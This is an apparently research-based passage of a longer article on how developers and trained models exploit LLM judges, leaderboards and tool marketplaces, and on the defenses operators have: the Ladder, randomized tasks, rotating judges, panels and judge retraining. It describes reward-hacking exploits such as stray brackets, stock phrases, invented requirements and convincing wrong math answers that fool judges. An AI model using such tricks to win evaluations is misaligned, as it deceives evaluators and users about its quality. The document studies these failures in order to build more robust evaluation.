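| Always choosing a tool that can answer, if there is one | 98% | 94% |
| With the vendors' original descriptions | 89% | 77% |
| After the Gemini sellers' rewriting | about 30% | 40% |
| Choosing at random | 28% | 35% |

Once the descriptions no longer differed, buyers tended to pick tools by their position in the list. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

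An advantage open to every seller can therefore cancel out among them and still harm buyers. If every competitor's judge bias b rose by the same 5 points, the ranking would stay the same and the only loss would be the wasted effort. But the worst sellers often have the most room to exaggerate. Suppose one tool returns 10 of the 12 types of data, another returns 2, and both describe themselves honestly. If both then start claiming all 12, the better tool adds 2 false claims and the worse one adds 10. Bias rises more for the tool with the lower true quality q, so the two now have equal scores and the buyer can't tell which is better.

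A judge in a model marketplace has more information than these buyers did, because it can read the answer itself. It can see when an answer omits a requested detail, but a buyer reading a tool description that promises the detail can't see whether the tool will provide it. The two situations are more alike when a judge can't verify what it reads, for example when an answer cites a source that the judge never opens. They are also more alike when a router chooses a model before any model has answered, if it relies on developers' descriptions of their models.

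The sellers in this market couldn't improve their tools, so they could compete only through their claims. Real developers can also raise q, and Arena's converging ratings may partly reflect that. The experiment also withheld prices, vendor names and usage counts from the buyers. Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of each tool's past performance, which would make a seller's prospects depend on results it can't rewrite. Tang and colleagues did not test whether such a record would have kept the Amazon buyers from choosing tools that answer nothing.

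## What repeated scoring gives away, and what secrecy and randomness buy

In the tool market, sellers learned what buyers liked by watching how often they chose each tool. Developers can learn from scores in the same way. If a developer enters two versions of a model that differ only in the length of their answers, the two scores show whether the evaluator rewards length. An operator can publish less or make the next test harder to predict, but both have drawbacks.

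### How scores give away a hidden answer key

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a secret answer key, and the operator publishes the accuracy of every submission. A participant who knows nothing submits random answers many times. Luck puts a typical submission a point or two above or below 50%. The participant reverses all the answers in each submission that scored below 50%, so that every submission is slightly better than chance, then combines them by majority vote on each question. Zheng (2015) simulated this attack in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, and the published score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The combined entry would still be right only half the time on new questions.

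Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that the attack can inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. The attack still works if the operator rounds published scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Publishing only exact ranks doesn't stop cheating either. Zheng describes a participant with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and watches which account moves ahead, until one account has every answer right.

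Developers can overfit to a fixed set of prompts even in a test of open-ended writing, which has no answer key to recover. They can keep whichever changes happened to score well on those prompts, even if the same changes wouldn't raise scores on others.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the developer's previous best. The operator chooses a margin and scores each submission privately. If the private score exceeds the displayed one by more than the margin, the operator displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the display stays as it was. With a margin of one point, six submissions might go like this:

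| Submission | Private score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 71 |
| 2 | 71.8 | 71 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 71 |
| 4 | 72.4 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 72 |
| 6 | 74.6 | 75 |

The developer can't tell that its second submission did better than its third, so it can't combine small lucky gains. On a 100-point scale, the display can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the developer makes. The proof uses this limit to count the possible sequences of displays and show that the test sample is very likely to be representative for all the submissions a developer might make in response.

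With a well-chosen margin, the displayed score is very likely to stay within a constant times (log k / n)^(1/3) of the true score of the developer's best submission so far. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this bound by only 1.26, compared with 10 for √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that every method has a worst-case error of at least order √(log k / n). Their guarantee is achievable because it covers only the best submission. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score every submission once a participant has adapted more than about n² of them to earlier results.

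The mechanism barely changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle photo contest and ranked them using a version that sets its own margin. The result was nearly the same as Kaggle's ranking. Zheng later found an attack on that version, but not on the one with a fixed margin.

Zheng's bound weakens as a participant adds accounts, becoming (M log k / n)^(1/3) for M accounts. Under the full inequality, keeping errors within 10 percentage points over 1,000 submissions, with 99% confidence, takes about 25,000 questions for one account and about 880,000 for 40. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary developers would cause much smaller errors. But 40 developers who can see one another's scores and study one another's models are somewhat like one participant with 40 accounts.

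The Ladder does not protect against judge bias, because the "true score" in its guarantee is the average that the same evaluator would give over all possible prompts. For a judge, that average includes the bias b as well as the quality q. If longer answers gain 5 points on every kind of prompt, the Ladder will display the gain immediately, and the displayed score will be correct under the guarantee's definition. The margin hides only small effects. A habit worth 0.4 points may not show up alone, but three such habits together could.

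### Why a published test rewards only what is on it

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a different problem, which remains even when test scores are perfectly accurate. An evaluator cares about many tasks but can test only some of them. Suppose society needs coding, translation and medical advice, and the evaluator can test only the first two. If it publishes its test, a developer that cares only about the score gains nothing by improving medical advice.

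In the formal model, each task f has a social weight μ(f), and the evaluator wants a high weighted average over all tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that if a fixed, published test omits some tasks, there are always cases in which the developer's best response is worse for society than another model it could have built. The theorem does not show that this happens with every such test. For example, the loss could be small if training on coding also improved medical advice.

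Their remedy is for the evaluator to announce that it will pick one task at random from a private list and score the model on that task alone. A developer that wants the highest expected score then weights each task by how likely it thinks that task is to be picked. If it gives coding a 50% chance, translation 30% and medical advice 20%, it will also work on medical advice, because it mistakenly believes the evaluator can test for it.

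The loss to society, or regret, is the gap between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. Truong and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π),

where π is the developer's beliefs about the draw and B is the most that any task's score can differ between two models. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the social weights in the example are 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is (10% + 0 + 10%)/2 = 0.1, and regret is at most 0.4B.

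This guarantee is weak because regret can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A more careful version of the same proof would replace 4B with 2B, which extends the useful range to a half. Either version requires developers whose beliefs are already close to what society needs, and the evaluator cannot measure those beliefs directly.

### What each round reveals

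A leaderboard runs for many rounds, and developers learn from each draw. Suppose the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, out of F tasks in all. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows all F tasks and starts with correct beliefs, which it holds about as firmly as if they rested on F observations. After t rounds, what it has seen makes up a share kt/(kt + F) of its beliefs. Its beliefs can have moved no further than that from the social weights, so

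regret ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + F).

The right-hand side reaches B when kt = F/3. With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the bound is therefore informative for 33 rounds. It is 0.36B at round 10 and 0.99B at round 33. After that, regret may still be small, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. With the tighter constant, the guarantee would last just under 100 rounds.

The evaluator could slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but the scores would then be noisier. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of σ, the average over k tasks has a standard error of about σ/√k. For σ = 20 points and a pool of 1,000 tasks, the trade-off looks like this:

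| Tasks per round | Standard error of a score | Rounds before the bound says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 333 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 33 |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 3 |

Ten rounds of 10 tasks give about the same precision as one round of 100 and reveal about as much, so averaging over rounds doesn't avoid the trade-off.

If the pool never changes, secrecy eventually fails altogether. A developer that has seen hundreds of coding and translation tasks and none on medical advice will conclude that medical advice isn't tested. It then trains as it would for a published test. New questions of the same kinds don't help, because the developer already knows which abilities the evaluator tests.

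The evaluator can restore the incentive only by finding what its list lacks, for example from users' complaints, and shifting the draw toward it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The tasks involved eight underlying skills, and the evaluator tested only four of them at first. Without corrections, regret kept rising, and it rose faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the draw toward gaps in each round, regret rose and then fell. Real evaluators may be much slower. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

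### Hiding parts of a judge

An operator with an LLM judge can keep the prompts, the judge model, the criteria and the scores secret, or draw some of them at random. In the randomized-evaluation model, higher scores always come from better performance, so the model leaves out judge bias. But the same reasoning applies to a biased judge, because a developer will pursue whatever it expects the judge to reward on average.

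Hidden prompts prevent a developer from fitting its model to particular questions, but not from exploiting a judge's bias that applies to every question. The null models that won on AlpacaEval had no access to its questions. Prompts also don't stay hidden for long, because an operator has to send them to a closed model's developer to get an answer.

Drawing criteria at random gives developers a reason to meet every criterion they think might be used. This could help with rubrics like the medical one, which mostly rewarded answers for including specified content. If accuracy and brevity might also count, padding an answer risks lowering its score. But those two criteria must be used at least sometimes, or developers will learn that they never count. A later section covers the related technique of removing criteria at random during training.

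Drawing the judge at random reduces the average gain from exploiting a bias if only some judges have it. Suppose a habit gains 10 points with one of five equally likely judges and nothing with the others. The average gain is 2 points. If the habit also gains 3 points with each of the other four, the average is 4.4. If all five judges share the bias equally, the average is the full 10.

Judges also differ in strictness, so a random draw adds noise. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show how to avoid much of it by using the judges in rotation, so that each scores an equal number of answers. In their test on MT-Bench, five models were both contestants and judges, and the reference ranking came from all the judges' scores together. With five verdicts per question, the top model differed from the reference in these shares of trials:

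| How the operator assigns judges | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on the same answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

Rotation cancels the differences in average strictness between judges. Having all five judges score the same answer cancels them too, but leaves only one answer per question to judge. If the operator shuffles the questions first and keeps the order secret, a developer can't know which judge will score which answer, so its incentives are the same as with a random draw. Zhu and colleagues note that any bias shared by all the judges remains in the result.

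Coarse scores, delays and query limits slow down a developer that learns about the judge through the operator, but they work poorly against large biases. Suppose longer answers gain 5 points on average, and the difference between two versions' scores on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 100 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 2 points, so one comparison will usually reveal the bias. A limit of one test per month would be more effective against a search through hundreds of small effects than against a single large bias like this.

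None of these limits matter if the developer can run the same judge itself. An operator that routes traffic also can't hide its scores completely, because developers see how many queries they receive and of what kind. If a developer's share of long-form writing requests doubles after an update, it has learned something about the judge.

### Do exploits carry over to another judge?

Keeping the judge secret helps most if tricks that work on public judges fail on the hidden one. The evidence is mixed, and whether they fail seems to depend on the kind of trick.

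Trivial strings transfer poorly between judges. Of those Lyu and colleagues tried on Qwen3.8-27B, the most successful was a stock phrase that passed on only 1.5% of math problems. A developer that relied on such a string would lose badly if the operator switched to this judge.

Convincing wrong answers carry over much better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school math problems, with the model itself as the judge and no reference answers. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed flat. Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

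| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. The increase was largest for the Qwen models, at 20 to 26 percentage points, and only 9 points for Llama. Much of the problem existed before training, when even Llama accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Training against three judges from different families at once produced answers that also fooled a Qwen3-14B judge Zhou had kept out of the training. That judge went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, though it was related to one of the three.

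The setting made exploitation easier because many answers were wrong, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason before answering, most answers were right and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found weaker transfer. Small Qwen2.5 models learned to fool Qwen2.5 judges on similar problems, and Llama-3.2-3B then scored the wrong answers that had succeeded. Wang measured the rise in Llama's acceptance rate from its starting level as a share of the largest possible rise. For answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, the figure was 5% for one trained model and below zero for the other. For answers that had fooled the two stronger judges, it ranged from 7% to 36%, although some of those answers were correct and the checking program had misread them.

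Wang found arithmetic slips about equally often under all three judges, though weak judges might be expected to accept cruder errors that other judges catch. Most of the successful answers were fluent solutions with a wrong setup or a single slip. In one, every step was right until the end, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Gains from training against one judge can also carry over to much stronger judges. One policy from Liu and colleagues, trained against a much smaller judge, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons under GPT-4.1 but scored only 39% on harder general prompts. Another, trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs, reached 86% on those prompts, partly by making up extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's. Policies built on two other starting models did not transfer as well, so a developer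 can't rely on the gains carrying over.

A hidden judge may therefore need to use a different method of judging, since coming from another company may not be enough. Zhou gave Qwen3-4B the wrong answers produced by training and told it to recompute the solution before deciding, but it still accepted 71.9% of them. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the answer it was judging. This second method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly.

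### Who can check a secret judge

Secrecy also makes the operator's mistakes harder to find. To show that a judge favors models trained on its own answers, a rival needs to know which model is the judge. In the Arena dispute, outsiders could measure unequal sampling and private testing largely because they had records of millions of battles. An operator that published only ranks would have been harder to challenge.

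Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions and answer keys. They would make its design public, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST does something similar for face recognition. It withholds its test images but publishes its protocols and analyses of errors, including differences between demographic groups.

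The data company Scale AI doesn't publish the prompts for its SEAL leaderboards, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. It excludes models that may have seen the prompts, but it also supplies training data to developers, whose models may have been trained on similar tasks. HELM, by contrast, publishes nearly all its prompts, outputs and scoring code, so anyone can check its results or train on its questions.

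Hidden questions are harder to keep secret here than on the SAT, because a developer can record every prompt its model receives, while a student remembers only a few questions. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing hidden questions regularly. They also describe an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer tells workers that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting their results. Choosing at random can work better than any fully transparent scheme if the workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about their own strengths. In other economic models, transparency works better, particularly when people respond to it by improving instead of gaming the measure.

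The division between content and design leaves open whether to publish an LLM judge. The paper counts the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct as content, which should be private, but it also lists scoring methods among the things to disclose. A judge model and its instructions fit both categories. Publishing them lets developers run the judge themselves and train against it, while hiding them prevents outsiders from testing the judge for family preference or for a weakness like accepting a single symbol as a correct answer.

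An operator can reduce this conflict by delaying disclosure. After each round, it could retire the judge and prompts and publish them with all the verdicts. Developers could then contest specific scores, and outsiders could look for bias, although a developer that had lost traffic would get its answer late. The release would also show developers what the operator tends to test and which judges it tends to choose, and any exploit they find in the retired judge might also work on its replacement.

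## Panels of judges and their shared errors

An operator can have several judges score every answer and combine the scores, instead of hiding its judge or drawing one at random. Such a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet analyzed majority votes on questions that have a correct answer. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time, and nine such judges do so 98% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* covers later versions with more realistic premises, but even under these, crowds are wise only "in suitable circumstances".

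Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem in support of Expert Orchestration, where specialized judges would form an "expert jury". But each judge would assess a different quality, whereas the theorem assumes that all voters answer the same question. If only one judge checks legality, the others can't outvote its mistakes. Assigning several judges to each quality would fix this, provided that their errors are independent.

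### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The average of their scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n for independent judges. The panel therefore averages out errors only as well as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

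Five judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. A hundred would count as less than 1.7, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Halving the correlation to 0.3 would raise the effective number for five judges to about 2.3, so reducing the correlation helps more than adding judges whose errors are just as correlated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same individual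 error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a test of pairwise preferences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although an operator needs trusted labels to know which judge is best.

Unanimous verdicts were also weaker evidence than they seem. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still only as informative as 2.7 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

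Other panels had similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts and found them equivalent to 2.6 independent judges, though the panel outperformed each of its members. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had judges predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Two judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the actual results.

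### Why different makers are not enough

Picking judges from different companies can lower r, but the gain varies. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the figures were 0.44 and 0.39, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent judges, less than the original nine were worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

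*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency more widely. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing weak judges with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but can make the remaining ones more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. A panel of leading models may thus overrate any competitor that shares their common mistakes, whoever made it. Family preference adds a smaller distortion, since a competitor with a judge from its own model family on the panel gets a partial bonus that the others don't. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's composition shifts its decisions.

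Even an accurate value of r can mislead an operator, because it describes only pairs of judges. Suppose three judges each err on 20% of answers, and each pair errs together on 8%. The correlation is 0.25 whether all three err together on 8% of answers or on none. If they all err together on 8%, the majority is wrong on 8% of answers, and the panel can be unanimous each time. If they never all err together, the majority is wrong on 24%, but the panel is never unanimously wrong.

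Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that real models resemble the first case more than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the problem is not limited to older systems. They were solving problems rather than judging answers, and 17 is a small number of problems. But if every judge on a panel accepts the same wrong answer, no vote among them can reject it.

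### What optimization does to a panel

These correlations were all measured on answers that nobody had optimized against the panel, and they will change once developers compete for its approval. As with a judge drawn at random, a trick that works on only one of three judges gains a third as much as one that works on all three. Training reinforces the shared trick more strongly, so a panel pushes developers toward the errors its judges share.

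Suppose each of three judges errs independently on 10% of answers, except that one trick always fools all three. If 1% of answers contain the trick, the correlation of errors is 0.08 and the panel is equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. If developers train until half of their answers contain it, the correlation rises to 0.82 and the panel is equivalent to only 1.1, even though the judges have not changed. An operator who relied on a correlation measured before opening the market would therefore overestimate the panel's value after this training.

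Choosing the highest-scoring answer favors errors that judges share, even without training. In the earlier best-of-16 example, where quality and bias varied equally, the winning answer gained 1.25 points of quality out of a possible 1.77. With five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the gain rises to 1.37, compared with 1.62 if their errors were independent. The panel also overrates the winning answer by about 0.93 points, of which 0.82 come from errors all five judges share.

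Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why the operator can't see this part in the scores. They split each judge's error into a shared component c and a component u that is specific to the judge. For n judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (n − 1)/n.

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average, which does not depend on c. If every judge adds 2 points to long answers, the scores look the same as they would if long answers were actually 2 points better. No analysis of the scores alone can separate the two cases without further assumptions. An operator who sends human experts only the answers on which the judges disagree will therefore miss the errors that developers have most reason to exploit.

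Researchers found this limit in reward models before LLM judges became common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that combining several reward models resisted reward hacking better than using one. The combination worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the trained policies still learned tricks that every model in the group rewarded. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a group of reward models grows, the policy trained on their average approaches the ideal one if their errors cancel out, and otherwise approaches the policy that best satisfies their shared bias.

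Later evidence also suggests that panels help only modestly. Afrin and Shihab had up to five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they inflated the winner's score less. Even so, the five-judge average picked a correct answer on only 10% of problems, though about 37% of problems had one among the 32. The model writing the answers was very weak, so these results are weak evidence about leading models.

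How much a varied panel helps probably depends on the kind of trick. Lyu and colleagues found that judges differ widely on crude tricks. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 63% of math problems, while another, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 strings they tested at most 0.4% of the time. A panel that requires xVerify's approval would block nearly all of these tricks. Plausible wrong solutions that fool one judge are much more likely than crude tricks to fool others, as the experiments in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* showed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether exploits transfer between a panel's members, as well as how often the members agree.

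### Five ways to combine three scores

The operator also has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose good answers deserve an 8 and bad ones a 5, and the operator accepts anything that scores at least 6.5. Judges A, B and C are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer finds a trick that adds 4 points to C's score for the developer's bad answers. The last column shows what happens if the trick works on all three judges.

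| Rule | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted, C fooled | Bad answers accepted, all fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 16% | 95% | 95% |
| Mean | 4% | 42% | over 99% |
| Median, or majority vote | 7% | 28% | 99% |
| Minimum, or unanimity | 40% | 2% | 86% |
| Learned weights (45%, 45%, 10%) | 6% | 13% | over 99% |

With a fixed pass mark, taking the median of three judges' scores gives the same result as a majority vote, and taking the minimum gives the same result as requiring a unanimous vote. Scores and votes differ when a router compares answers by score, because votes don't record whether an answer passed narrowly or clearly.

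The mean rejects the fewest good answers because it makes the best use of honest scores, but it also lets through a third of the trick's effect. The median limits how much one judge can change the result. The minimum nearly eliminates the trick's effect but rejects two good answers in five, partly because of the pass mark. If the operator lowers the pass mark to 5 for the minimum only, the rule rejects 7% of good answers and accepts 25% of the bad ones, almost the same as a majority vote. Faustino warns against taking the maximum, because a single contaminated judge then decides the result. Here the maximum would accept 97% of the bad answers with only C fooled.

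No rule helps much in the last column. Even the minimum accepts 86% of the bad answers, and it rejects the other 14% only because the judges' scores are noisy.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured the cost of unanimity on real judges. Three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had to accept or reject short factual claims without looking anything up. In half of the claims, the researchers had changed a number or a name:

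| What the researchers changed | Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Majority | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Numbers | Unanimity | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Names | Majority | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Names | Unanimity | 3.5% | 39.4% |

For numbers, requiring unanimity halved the shares of both false and true claims accepted, so an accepted claim was no more likely to be true than before. It worked better for names. On false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three judges were wrong together more often than independent judges would have been, 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names.

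Giving the same three judges a trusted reference text helped far more than changing the voting rule, and they then accepted every true claim and none of the false ones. These false claims were easy to catch because they directly contradicted the reference. References didn't help with self-contradictory claims, for which false acceptances rose from about 1% to 14%.

The median has a clearer advantage when a judge malfunctions. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied failures such as unreadable judge output that the software records as zero, which happened on up to 33% of items for the smallest model. Replacing the mean with the geometric median, a version of the median for judges that score several qualities at once, cut the error by about 19% when corrupted judges gave random extreme scores. The gain was much larger when corrupted scores could lie far outside the scale, but an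 operator can simply reject such scores. With three judges, the method tolerates one corrupted judge but not two, so a trick that fools two judges also breaks it.

### The learned system built for Expert Orchestration

Learned weights do well in the example because the operator knows that C is unreliable, but in practice the weights have to come from labeled answers. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) extended Faustino's hackathon project into a fuller test of this idea in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. Llama-3.1-405B supplied the target scores for 2,000 answers by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The researchers then trained two small models to predict the target from the ten judges' scores.

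The better of the two explained 57.8% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 49.8% for the plain average of the judges and 35.3% for the best single judge. Simple linear fits reached 54.4%, so more than half of the improvement over the average may not matter to a router. Fitting a line to the average corrects its scale but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same answer still ranks first.

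The learned system also performed well when the researchers made judges too harsh or too generous, which cut the plain average's result by up to 40%. But these distortions didn't change how each judge ranked the answers, as a developer's trick would by raising the scores of some bad answers but not good ones. Nobody trained a model against the system, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown. The target scores also came from a language model, so any mistake it shares with the judges would count as a correct prediction.

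The system learned to give the harmlessness judge little weight because harmlessness was a weak predictor of the simulated preferences. A developer competing under this system would have little reason to make answers safer. Biased labels are another risk. Shifting half of the training labels up or down, or squeezing them toward the middle of the scale, reduced the share of variation explained to below 40%.

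More elaborate methods try to correct for shared errors. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences, such as answer length, that affect several judges at once, and reports more accurate results than voting or averaging. In Afrin and Shihab's math test, however, neither CARE nor any other rule clearly beat the plain mean at picking correct answers. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard method to estimate each judge's error rates, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

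Weights also change which judge developers target. In the three-judge example, a trick that adds 4 points to C's score raises the combined score by only 0.4 under the learned weights. The same trick on A raises it by 1.8, compared with 1.3 under the plain mean. The weights reflect which judge was unreliable when the operator collected the labels, so once developers target A, the operator needs new labels to detect that A has become less reliable.

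## Repairing and auditing the judge while developers adapt

Fresh expert labels can show an operator that its judge has become unreliable. The operator must then repair the judge, or measure its errors and correct for them. The operator receives only finished models, so it cannot use the many remedies from research on reward hacking that change the training.

### Remedies that only a developer can apply

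The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as it drifts from its starting version. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different one. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the judge's score, where a small change to the answer makes the score collapse, whereas a good answer stays good after a small change. Their method therefore maximizes

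average judge score − γ × (steepness)².

Steepness is the length of the gradient, which measures how fast the average score changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test this against an LLM judge, they trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school math problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows the trained models' true accuracy on test problems:

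| Training | 0.5-billion model | 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based checker, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without constraints on training, the larger model lost nearly all its ability. Models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also steer a model toward a region where the judge's score is wrong but barely changes. A judge that overrates every long answer might create such a region.

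Operators can't require this method because they can't check whether a developer used it. Developers competing for the judge's score also have a reason to avoid the method, since the score rose most sharply in training without restraint. Where a program can check the final answer, operators can replace the judge with that program. As the last row of the table shows, this worked better than either restraint.

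Detection methods can have the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent caught all six hacked runs in the planted-bias experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues. But the agent audited training runs, which an operator never sees.

### Training the judge on its failures

An operator can add a judge's known failures to its training data. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 truncated answers to 160,000 ordinary graded ones. The truncated answers were the first sentences of solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and such sentences usually just announce what will follow. A judge trained only on the original data accepted one stock opening phrase on 10.9% of general reasoning questions, compared with 2.0% for the judge trained on both sets. The new judge still agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). However, the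 researchers tested it only on fixed answers and did not train a model against it.

After half of their ten runs on math problems collapsed, Li, Wu and Liu retrained the judge on the exploits they had found and repeated the training, according to Gupta and Joshi. The average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed across two datasets did so again with the retrained judges. But a new search found other short strings that these judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

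An operator has to keep retraining the judge on known failures. In all four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, the model exploited a different one. The operator can't repair every flaw at once, but it can use the answers that competing models already submit to estimate how often each flaw is triggered, and start with the most frequent.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a judge uses a rubric, a model can learn a shortcut that satisfies one criterion and earns the reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make that reward less dependable by randomly removing about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They keep at least three criteria and reward the model on those that remain. They score all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores stay comparable.

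Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. Under the full rubric, both lead by 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. The more erratic signal should make the model learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

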